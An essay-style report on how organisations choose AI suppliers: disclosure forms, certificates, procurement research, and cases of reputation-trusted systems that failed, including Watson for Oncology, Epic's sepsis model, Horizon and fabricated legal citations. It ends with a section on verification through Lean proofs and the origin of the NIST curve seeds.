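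An employer can't count the mistakes in AI-assisted work if it doesn't know which work involved AI. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI assistant for its doctors might not know that half of them already use one, or how often the answers have been wrong.

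## How organisations choose AI systems

Much of what researchers know about how organisations choose AI systems comes from local governments in the United States, where suppliers' written answers to buyers' questions are often public.

### What suppliers disclose

The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, asks AI suppliers to fill in a form called the AI FactSheet. Its 23 open-ended questions cover topics such as the system's purpose, training data and performance. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

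On 21 of the 39 forms, the supplier gave no performance results. Eighteen of those suppliers mentioned a way of measuring performance but gave no figure. Other suppliers gave a figure without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A city official can't tell from such a figure how hard the questions were, or whether a rival's 85% on different questions is better or worse. No supplier reported a test on public data, which would have made comparison easier.

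When asked about performance, some suppliers gave figures on something else. One wrote that its product cut report-writing time by 70% to 90%. That matters to a buyer, but a system that wrote reports full of mistakes could save just as much time.

Suppliers were much better at explaining what their products were for. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable list, and suppliers told the researchers they used them to attract customers. They also worried that competitors would read their answers, and one described its methods as "our edge". This is a good reason not to disclose how a system works, but publishing an error rate would reveal very little about that. Many suppliers also build on another company's language model and don't know what data it learned from, but they could still test the finished product.

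Filling in the form is voluntary, and the coalition mainly checks that it is complete, not that the answers are true. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the form to start a conversation with the supplier. One official described a supplier that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the agency not to use them against it. Other suppliers may tell buyers more in private, but buyers would have to know what to ask.

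### Certificates that cover something else

Without useful performance figures, public bodies often look for certificates or audit reports. These are usually SOC 2 reports, in which an independent auditor assesses how a company protects its customers' data, and certificates that the company meets International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards, such as the one for information security. A hospital has good reason to want these before it hands over patients' records, but they don't show whether a system interprets blood tests correctly. Even ISO 42001, which is specifically about AI, covers how a company manages its AI work, not whether its products are accurate.

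A security certificate could provide weak evidence that a system is accurate if companies that are careful about security also tend to be careful about accuracy. Suppose 80% of suppliers with accurate systems have a certificate, compared with 60% of suppliers with inaccurate ones. A buyer who initially gave a system a 50% chance of being accurate should raise that estimate to 57% on seeing the certificate. The audit needed for a certificate takes money and staff time, so asking for certificates probably favours large suppliers whether or not their systems are better.

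Buyers use these certificates partly because no equally established certificate exists for accuracy or bias, and partly out of habit from buying other software, where security is often the main worry. G2 Digital Markets' *The State of Software Buying in 2026* reports a survey of 3,385 business software buyers in which 58% said they looked for security details on review sites, more than for any other kind of information. The most common reason for dropping a supplier from the final list was a gap in security or compliance (55%), followed by contract terms (52%) and a poor trial (50%). These priorities make sense for a payroll program, which will nearly always add up correctly. But an AI system can work as its makers intended and still give wrong answers, so buyers who run only their usual checks will miss the main risk.

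### How purchases avoid or survive a review

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Several of the cities were only beginning to write rules for AI at the time, so some of their practices have probably changed.

The employees said suppliers often refused to share basic information, claiming it was their intellectual property. Cities asked, for example, how accurate a system was for different demographic groups, or whether the supplier would train its models on the city's data. Some buyers didn't know what to ask. One team bought a chatbot without ever discussing the risk of false answers with the supplier.

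Other buyers asked good questions but couldn't interpret the answers. A privacy specialist said her department asked suppliers for their R-squared value, a measure of how closely a model's predictions match what happened, but didn't know what value would be good enough. Cities also generally had to sign a contract before they could use a system, so they couldn't judge it by trying it first.

Cities formally buy things through a competition in which officials score suppliers' proposals, but most of the AI the researchers heard about had reached the cities in other ways. Employees could often use a city payment card to buy anything below a certain price without telling the people who review technology. Free tools and donated systems could also avoid review, and suppliers added AI features to software that cities already used. One procurement director explained that price limits let a city concentrate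 on its riskiest purchases. These limits work badly for AI, because a free transcription tool can expose residents' private information as easily as an expensive one.

Cities can also save a lot of work by adopting a contract that another government has already negotiated. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) warns that this can commit many governments to the same terms. It analysed AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and classed 77% of the provisions as standard wording, while 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. As in an information cascade, the supplier can also gain many government customers even though perhaps only the first evaluated the product.

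A review makes a difference only if reviewers can stop a purchase. In one city, where approval was compulsory, a supplier told the technology director that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary, and she refused to buy the system. Reviewers elsewhere could only advise. Johnson and colleagues report that many purchases went ahead although the supplier hadn't met the city's standards, but they don't say how many. They blame existing contracts and conflicts between employees' goals, and don't mention suppliers' fame as a cause.

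Buyers may not learn much more about a system after they sign a contract. One city's supplier of gunshot detectors provided neither performance results nor advice on how to measure performance, so employees had to devise their own measures. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a Canadian college that uses a vendor's platform to predict which students will drop out. The college's data scientists can give the platform more data, but they can't adjust the algorithms it selects. They can still compare its predictions with which students left, although this becomes harder once advisers have acted on the predictions.

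### What companies say about their choices

Even large companies, which have more money and technical staff than most cities, tend to prefer suppliers they already know. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, report that 65% of 100 senior executives surveyed at large companies preferred to buy from established suppliers when they could. The executives' three main reasons were trust, integration with their existing systems and simpler purchasing. Only trust relates to reputation, and even that may come from years of using a supplier's products.

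The study was written by employees of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. The firm also makes money from start-ups, so it has little reason to exaggerate how much companies prefer those start-ups' competitors. But the executives weren't a random sample, and they all worked at companies that were already using AI.

Surveys of software buyers in general suggest that reputation matters most at the start of the selection process. Gartner Digital Markets' *Making the List* (2025) surveyed 3,500 buyers, who had an average of 4.4 suppliers in mind before doing any research. Reputation was the most common reason for listing a supplier at this stage (53%), followed by previous experience with the supplier (48%). In the final decision, the most common factor was a trial of the product (62%).

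Reputation can matter even when buyers test products, because it can affect which suppliers they consider. Eighty-one percent of the buyers said they bought from their first list most or all of the time, and on average they had serious contact with only 2.5 suppliers. A trial can show which of the suppliers tested has the best product, but it can't identify a better one from a supplier nobody thought of.

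Buyers are now asking chatbots for suggestions. In a March 2026 survey of 1,076 buyers by G2 Digital Markets, 55% said AI chat influenced their shortlists. This could help lesser-known suppliers if chatbots carefully match their suggestions to a buyer's needs, or famous ones if chatbots mostly repeat the names that people write about most.

In Gartner Digital Markets' survey, 67% of buyers who were likely to rely only on a supplier's own information regretted at least one recent purchase, compared with 34% of those who were unlikely to. *AI Adoption in Software Market* (Jain, 2026) reports figures for the 3,385 buyers in the later survey. About 33% of those who had both regrets and a disrupted installation had adopted AI aggressively, compared with 17% of those who had neither.

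These figures are weak evidence that buyers should check what suppliers tell them. Companies that adopt AI aggressively probably buy more software, so they have more chances to regret a purchase. Both surveys also come from businesses that run software review sites, and these businesses benefit when buyers look for information beyond the supplier's own.

### Why buyers prefer suppliers they know

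Fear of blame may explain the preference that Wang and colleagues found, but there are other possible explanations. Changing suppliers may cost too much, purchasing rules may make the existing supplier easier to use, or the established products may actually be better.

Each of the other three has some support. The executives mentioned integration and simpler purchasing. Some companies were still using OpenAI's older models because they had adopted them early and found they worked well enough. Quality seems to matter too. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, was gaining customers quickly, and executives who chose it for software development and data analysis said its models had improved rapidly. Switching can't be too hard, at least between models, because 81% of the companies were using or testing models from three or more families.

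An earlier survey by the same firm suggests that people can be satisfied with a familiar product because they haven't tried another. Software developers rated how likely they were to recommend Microsoft's Copilot, and their score fell by 48 points after they tried Cursor, a newer coding tool. A manager who asked them about Copilot before they tried Cursor would have got a much more favourable answer.

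None of these surveys asked about fear of blame, and buyers might not admit to it if asked. People can also be wrong about their own priorities. In *What are the priorities of bureaucrats?*, Tukiainen, Blesse and colleagues (2024) tested officials' priorities with a conjoint experiment. Each of 933 procurement officials in Finland and Germany made six choices between pairs of imaginary purchases, which differed at random in price, quality, the number of bids, the official's experience with the supplier, whether the supplier was local and whether anyone had complained in court.

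When asked directly, the officials said that quality was their top priority, but their past experience with the supplier affected their choices most. Compared with not knowing the supplier, a bad past experience made them 41 percentage points less likely to choose a purchase in Finland and 47 points less likely in Germany. Knowing and trusting the supplier made them only about 8 points more likely to choose it. The comparison with quality is a little unfair, because the experiment never offered them worse quality than they expected.

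The officials treated prices in a similar way. A much higher price than expected made them 27 to 29 percentage points less likely to choose a purchase, while a much lower one made no clear difference. Fear of blame might explain this, since a bad supplier or a high price attracts criticism and a bargain may go unnoticed. But most people dislike losses more than they like equal gains even when nobody is watching, and Tukiainen and colleagues say their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. They also found no evidence that career incentives affected the officials' choices, which counts a little against the idea that the officials were protecting their careers.

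An unknown supplier was therefore at only a modest disadvantage when officials could see the price and promised quality. This is encouraging for new companies, but AI buyers often lack reliable information about quality. The experiment also wasn't about AI, and it tested the effect of officials' own experience with suppliers rather than the effect of fame.

No study seems to have isolated the effect of an AI supplier's name on what organisations buy. Researchers could do this by showing buyers the same written bid under either a famous or an unknown name, much as Huber and colleagues did with the finance paper. They could then vary other details to find out why the name mattered.

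| Explanation | What researchers could vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of blame | Whether buyers will have to defend their choice to a superior | The famous name helps more when they will |
| Cost of switching | Whether the buyer already uses the supplier | Buyers favour their current supplier, famous or not |
| Purchasing rules | Whether both suppliers have an approved contract | The preference shrinks when both do |
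| Better products | Whether buyers see both systems' results on the same test | The name matters less when they do |

The bids would also have to offer the same price, support and assurance that the supplier will stay in business. Otherwise, a preference for the famous name might just reflect the advantages of a large company. Even then, the experiment would show only what buyers believe about quality. To find out whether they are right, somebody would have to test the systems they rejected as well as the ones they bought.

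## Systems that were trusted on reputation and failed

Most of what outsiders know about bad technology purchases comes from audits, lawsuits, journalists and researchers who tested a product after people had started using it. Some of the best-documented failures involve names that would have reassured almost any buyer.

### IBM's Watson and cancer treatment

IBM's computer system Watson became famous in 2011 by winning the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. In June 2012, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston signed a contract with IBM to use Watson to build an "Oncology Expert Advisor". The advisor was meant to combine patients' records with medical literature and help doctors elsewhere give the same care as MD Anderson's specialists. When MD Anderson (2013) announced a prototype, it said it was using Watson in its mission to eradicate cancer.

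Doctors elsewhere never got to use the system. A University of Texas audit, reported by the technology magazine CIO, found that the hospital had spent $62 million, including almost $40 million on IBM and over $21 million on the consultancy PwC, nearly all of it without the board's approval. In September 2016 the system was still not in clinical use, and IBM agreed with the university that nobody should use it to treat patients.

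The auditors examined the purchasing, not the technology, so their report doesn't show that Watson gave bad advice. *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*, in Becker's Hospital Review, includes IBM's reply that the project was a success and that the system agreed with experts 90% of the time. The hospital caused some of the trouble by expanding the project from one type of leukaemia to six and then to lung cancer, and by changing in 2016 to a new records system that Watson couldn't read.

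The audit showed that the purchase had received little scrutiny. Six of the contracts, worth $51.4 million, involved no competition, and two of those lacked a formal justification. The university's chancellor acknowledged that the hospital had paid contractors whether or not they finished the work originally agreed. He said goals naturally shift in a research project, but the records were too incomplete to show whether the contractors had met the new goals either.

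It isn't clear that anyone lost a job over the Watson project. According to Xconomy's *DePinho Announces His Departure from Houston's MD Anderson*, the audit blamed Lynda Chin, who had led the project and was married to the hospital's president, Ronald DePinho. She had left in 2015, was by then a vice chancellor of the University of Texas System, and defended her work. DePinho resigned in March 2017, and CIO linked his resignation to the project. But HealthExec's *MD Anderson president submits resignation amid budget troubles* mentions about 1,000 job cuts and a $267 million shortfall in one year, which was blamed on the new records system, so Watson was probably a minor reason for his resignation.

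IBM sold Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, for $200 to $1,000 per patient. A 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, republished in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that the recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering. They entered the treatments they preferred, sometimes on thin evidence, and the training didn't take account of whether patients survived. The head of one American hospital group had believed the system drew on how doctors around the world treated each cancer and what had worked best.

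Buyers were relying on the reputations of a famous computer company and a famous hospital. The hospital's reputation was decent evidence that its doctors knew how to treat cancer in New York, but weaker evidence that software could apply their preferences to patients in South Korea. The national insurance system there didn't cover the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer.

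IBM had not run a clinical trial or let outside scientists test the product. All but one of the existing studies came from paying customers, had IBM staff among the authors, or both. Andrew Norden, a former deputy health chief at IBM, replied that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes either. The comparison is poor because the benefit of a parachute is obvious, while cancer specialists often disagree about which treatment is best. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor and researcher, explained the lack of a trial more convincingly. He said hospitals were already buying the product, so a disappointing result could only hurt IBM.

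Hospitals could check Watson's advice against their own doctors' decisions. Doctors in Denmark did so, found that the two agreed in about 33% of cases, and decided not to buy the system. Agreement was higher in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021), which combined nine studies from China, India and South Korea. In 81.5% of cases, teams of specialists chose a treatment that Watson had recommended or listed for consideration. The figure was 52.7% when counting only the treatments Watson had recommended.

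Agreement with specialists is an odd test of software, because a hospital with good specialists gains little from software that agrees with them. When the two disagree, the agreement figures can't show which was right. Somebody would have had to compare patients' outcomes to find out.

IBM's own staff had recorded serious complaints. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) summarises STAT's later reporting on slides that Norden had presented internally in mid-2017. In one example, Watson recommended a drug for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, despite the drug's warning against use in patients with severe bleeding. According to the documents, such problems arose partly because one or two doctors had trained Watson on a small number of invented cases. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied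 that invented cases could reflect new treatments faster than old records could.

A doctor at Jupiter Hospital in Florida told IBM that his hospital had bought the system "for marketing" and couldn't use it for most cases. For that purpose, the hospital was arguably paying for the name, and an accuracy test would have been irrelevant.

Memorial Sloan Kettering believed that the unsafe recommendations had come up in testing and that no real patient had received them. Fortune (2018) also reported that no patients were harmed. Most hospitals had specialists who could overrule the software. The risk was greater at a hospital in Mongolia's capital that had no cancer specialists and followed Watson nearly 100% of the time. Its patients may well have done better than with generalists alone, but its doctors were the least able to notice a mistake.

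Bloomberg's *IBM Sells Some Watson Health Assets for More Than $1 Billion* (2022) reports that IBM spent roughly $4 billion on acquisitions for its health business, which never made a profit, before agreeing to sell part of it.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can quickly damage organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first who has it. Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic patient records in the United States, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and warns staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

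Epic reported the model's accuracy as an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (about 18%), but only 12% of those involved sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to evaluate about 38 patients with alerts for each one whose treatment the model might have sped up.

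Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from hospital bills and counted it as starting when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore get credit for spotting patients whose doctors had already spotted them, which a hospital that saw only the AUC couldn't have known.

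Epic's other prediction tools have a mixed record. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the outside tests of each tool and compared the results with Epic's figures.

| What the tool predicts | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Patient getting seriously worse | 0.80 | 0.79 |
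| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned return to hospital | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Some of the differences come from testing on different kinds of patients. Two of the three end-of-life studies, for instance, covered only people with cancer, while the third, of older people in general, found an AUC of 0.82. But all five tools had the same famous name, and a buyer couldn't have told from it that the first figure would hold up and the second wouldn't. The sepsis model's AUC also varied between hospitals, from 0.54, hardly better than guessing, to 0.72.

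Epic released a clearly better second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same visits. False alarms remained common. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 out of 100 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied a famous hospital's setting could get far too many alerts or too few.

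All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own past patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it without this adjustment at three hospitals near Boston, where it ran in the background and staff couldn't see its scores. The AUC was 0.86 when measured the usual way, by each patient's highest score. It was 0.62 when the researchers checked, for each hour of a stay, whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours. By this hourly measure, which is closer to what a ward nurse would experience, there were about 24 false alerts for each true one.

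None of these studies measured how many patients died because of a missed warning. Doctors can recognise sepsis without software, so a missed warning doesn't always lead to a missed diagnosis. A hospital that already used Epic's records could adopt the model as one more feature, so it is also hard to say who chose it. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

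### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon was accounting software built for the Post Office by ICL, a British company that became part of Fujitsu. The Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most British post offices, soon found that it showed shortfalls they could not explain. Their contracts generally made them responsible for losses, so many covered the shortfalls from their savings. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases connected with Horizon. The Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions.

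Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who wanted to rely on a computer's records had to show that it had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it impractical. This left courts with an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Sub-postmasters who blamed Horizon therefore had to produce some evidence of a fault, but the fault records belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office.

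Presuming that a computer was working properly can be unjust even when the system is fairly reliable. Suppose there are 12,000 branches, and each year a software fault creates a large false shortfall in one in 1,000 of them. That affects 12 innocent sub-postmasters a year. If another 12 steal similar amounts, half of those with a large shortfall are innocent, even though the software worked properly in 99.9% of branches. The presumption is based on how computers usually behave, but a court needs to know how often large shortfalls come from faults.

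A lawsuit by 555 sub-postmasters, led by Alan Bates, prompted a thorough check of Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. In December 2019, after experts on both sides had examined Fujitsu's fault records, the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its faults could cause false shortfalls in branch accounts. Fujitsu's staff had also been able to change those accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 sub-postmasters' convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

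A public inquiry led by the retired judge Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon system could make errors, while the Post Office continued to maintain that Horizon's data were always accurate. At least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation.

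ICL's reputation helped it win the Horizon contract, but so did its low price and its willingness to take on financial risk. Status mattered more afterwards, when courts had to decide between a shopkeeper's word and the records of a national institution.

Those responsible have suffered much less than the sub-postmasters. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive from 2012 to 2019, lost an honour. Rose (2026), in *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers*, reported in October that the board advising on compensation was worried that legal regulators might not have enough power to investigate the lawyers involved. Some convictions are still unresolved. The government's benefits department prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters with the Post Office's support, and the 2024 law didn't cover those cases. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its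 heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July on complaints that the department was slow to review them.

In early 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption. Reform is difficult because the old rule could apply to a breathalyser or a text message as well as to a national accounting system. The ministry therefore suggested treating routine digital evidence differently from evidence that software generates. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) tracks the inquiry's recommendations and was last updated in October.

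### Publishers, consultants and made-up citations

Anyone with access to a library or a legal database can check whether a cited work exists, but people have skipped even this basic check because a well-known name was involved.

After judges began fining lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, the established legal publishers offered their own AI research tools. LexisNexis advertised its tool's linked citations as "hallucination-free". In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, tested these tools on more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. LexisNexis's tool hallucinated on more than 17% of the questions, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool on about a third.

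LexisNexis replied that it had promised only that the linked citations were real, not that every answer was right. That promise could be true even when an answer was wrong, since a link can lead to a real case that has nothing to do with the point. The publishers' names were some guide to reliability, because their tools did better than GPT-4, a general language model that hallucinated on 43% of the same questions. But a lawyer who took the advertisement to mean that the answers needed no checking would have been misled.

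These results apply to earlier versions of the companies' products. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published a comparison using about 200 legal research questions. ChatGPT and three specialised tools from small companies all scored between 74% and 78%, while lawyers scored 69%. The comparison didn't include Thomson Reuters or LexisNexis, so it couldn't show whether lawyers who pay for the best-known brands get better answers.

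Lawyers also trust work from other law firms. In a 2025 insurance case in California, a lawyer at the firm Ellis George made an outline with AI tools, including Westlaw's and Google's, and sent it to colleagues at K&L Gates, a much larger firm. The colleagues used the outline in a brief without checking its citations. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. The court-appointed official who discovered this wrote that the brief had almost persuaded him. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

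Australia's employment department paid Deloitte, one of the world's largest consultancies, about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, and published the report in 2025. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, didn't recognise a book that the report credited to a colleague. He then found about 20 errors, including references to academic works that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

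Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model and repaid the last part of its fee. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed. They may be sound, but a client who can't judge a review relies on its references as a sign of careful work, and some of these references were fake. A librarian could have identified most of the fakes in an afternoon, for a tiny fraction of the fee.

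### Whether famous suppliers fail more often

A list of failures can't show which kind of supplier fails more often, so such cases are not enough to conclude that buyers should avoid famous suppliers. Guy Ward Thomas draws that conclusion in his Computer Weekly article, which lists an IBM system that garbled orders at McDonald's drive-throughs, a project with the German software company SAP that the supermarket chain Lidl abandoned after spending $500 million, and Horizon. As an investor in start-ups, he also has an interest in that conclusion.

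Suppose organisations buy 1,000 systems from famous suppliers and 200 from unknown ones. One in ten of the famous suppliers' systems fails, and journalists report a fifth of those failures. One in five of the unknown suppliers' systems fails, but journalists report a twentieth of those. Readers will see 20 stories about famous suppliers and two about unknown ones, although the unknown suppliers' systems are twice as likely to fail.

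Builder.ai, a London start-up, was a small supplier whose failure did make the news. It offered to build apps for businesses with the help of an AI assistant called Natasha. Its investors, including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, put in more than $450 million altogether. Podolny's point that people judge a firm partly by whom it deals with applies here, because Microsoft's name would have been familiar even to customers who were new to Builder.ai.

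There had been warnings. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that the company, then called Engineer.ai, relied mostly on human programmers for work it attributed to AI. In 2025, a review cut its estimate of the previous year's sales from $220 million to about $55 million. A lender seized most of its cash, and the company entered insolvency in May. Many customers were left with unfinished apps, and most of the staff lost their jobs. Microsoft lost money too, both as an investor and as a supplier whose bills hadn't been paid. (A popular story that 700 engineers in India had been pretending to be the AI assistant seems to be false.)

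Microsoft's investment didn't mean it had tested the apps. An investor can reasonably back ten start-ups expecting most to fail, since one big success may pay for the rest, but a customer needs its chosen start-up to survive.

Medical devices provide better evidence on failure rates because American regulators publish lists of approvals and recalls. Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues studied 950 AI devices in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 and found that 60 of them accounted for 182 recalls. Publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices but had more than 90% of the recalls, or at least eight times as many per device as other companies.

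This doesn't show that their devices were worse, since faults in widely used products are more likely to be found. If each of the listed companies' devices had ten times as many users, they could have had fewer recalls per user. A recall can also be a good sign about a supplier, since a small company that never checks how its device performs may never find a reason to recall it. And a company can be listed on the stock market without being famous. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that a large company's product is unlikely to need recalling.

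A fairer comparison would test large and small suppliers' systems on the same patients. Wong and colleagues note that the reported accuracy of some less widely used sepsis models, such as COMPOSER and Sepsis Watch, is better than that of Epic's second version. But those results came from other hospitals, and outside tests of Epic's tools show that measured accuracy can vary widely between groups of patients.

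There is also no good count of what happens to the people who choose these systems. A speaker in a Canadian parliamentary committee said that no one ever got fired for hiring IBM, "except maybe with Phoenix", a government payroll system that paid tens of thousands of public servants wrongly (openparliament.ca). To test the saying properly, researchers would need to follow managers whose purchases failed equally badly, some from famous suppliers and some from unknown ones, and see which managers kept their jobs.

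## Can direct checking replace status?

Checking the references in Deloitte's report would have been easy. Finding out whether Watson's advice helped cancer patients would have taken a long trial, and everyone else would have had to trust the people who ran it. So even direct checking requires some trust in other people, though mathematical proofs checked by a computer require the least.

### Proofs that a computer checks

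Mathematicians rely on one another more than outsiders might expect. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding the original proofs of some famous theorems in his own field, even after attending the authors' talks. He trusted the authors and whoever else had read the papers.

A proof checker such as Lean removes most of this dependence. The author writes the theorem and proof in Lean's formal language, where every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. Authors can find the steps however they like, including by asking an AI system, because the check doesn't depend on who wrote them. Anyone worried about a bug in the kernel can run the proof through an independently written checker.

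Lean's kernel can't check whether a theorem states what its author intended. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, which include no negative numbers, so a formula with subtraction may not mean what it seems to. An author could also prove something easier than the theorem's name suggests, or add the conclusion as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, but a person has to read the list and the theorem.

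noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release that lists its 12 main results with the axioms each one uses. Someone checking whether the formal versions match the intended results still has to read 12 statements, but not 249 pages.

OpenAI published a Lean proof in October 2026 when its AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle that gives a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false or C is true" and asks whether all of them can hold at once. With n true-or-false variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Researchers had used the hypothesis since 1999 to argue that many other problems are hard.

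Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new method's running time. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, it is

2^(n × log log n ÷ √(log n)).

The fraction that replaces c shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can work.

Fortnow wrote that post two days after the announcement. He hadn't verified the proof, but thought it safe to assume the hypothesis was false. He was deferring, but he had unusually good grounds. Besides the Lean proof, there was a separate paper from Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had already posted simpler proofs. People who rewrite a proof have a good chance of noticing a gap in it, so they aren't what Goldman calls non-discriminating reflectors.

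Somebody still had to compare the formal theorem with the hypothesis. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, reports that the Lean statement is correct, though it proves a slightly worse running time than the paper does. He also calculated that the method tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could hold. The theorem is important for theory but won't help anyone solve real puzzles faster.

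Checking a proof doesn't give anyone an understanding of the result. As a student, Fortnow worked through every step of a difficult proof but had nothing to say when his supervisor asked for the intuition behind it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

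Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show who deserves credit for it. Scientific American reported that Lean certification all but guaranteed that another OpenAI proof, about the equations of fluid flow, was correct. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had tackled the problem after learning of a method he and a colleague were using on a related one. OpenAI denied the allegation.

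Translating a proof into Lean can be hard. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a step so obvious that he left it out when he wrote up the proof in January 2025. The step was that a computer can quickly carry out a few simple operations on strings of bits, and he found it very complicated to formalise. Before he published the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a result in the same area, and he added that readers should maybe ignore the whole post.

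Formal proofs may soon cover much more of mathematics, but they won't help the woman with high ferritin. Whether an infection raised it depends on facts about her body that can't be deduced from axioms.

### Where the NIST curves came from

Some questions of fact are nearly as easy to settle, because anyone can repeat the result on their own computer. One example involves the elliptic curves that many websites use for digital signatures, which show that a message is genuine. NIST, the US standards agency, published a set of these curves in 2000. Each came from an arbitrary number called a seed, which a program scrambles to produce part of the curve's formula. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from.

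The scrambling makes it impractical to aim for a particular curve. But if the NSA had secretly known how to break one curve in a million, it could have tried a few million seeds to find a breakable one. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that people had reason to be suspicious, because the NSA put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator.

For 26 years, users relied partly on the standing of two government agencies and partly on the fact that nobody had publicly broken the curves. The best available story was that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had made the seeds from a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the wording. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty to anyone who could find the original phrase.

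Anthropic's team, using its model Claude, discovered that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, not from a joke. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by writing his own version of the program. It produces the seed of P-256, one of the main curves, as its 1,842nd candidate when it starts from the clock reading for 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 and takes 20 bytes at a time. The seed is 160 bits long, so a match by chance is practically impossible.

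When an answer is hard to find but easy to check, the status of whoever found it hardly matters. Anyone who can program can run the same short check, so nobody has to trust Anthropic, Claude or Valsorda about this. People could have run it at any time since 2000 if they had thought of trying the clock.

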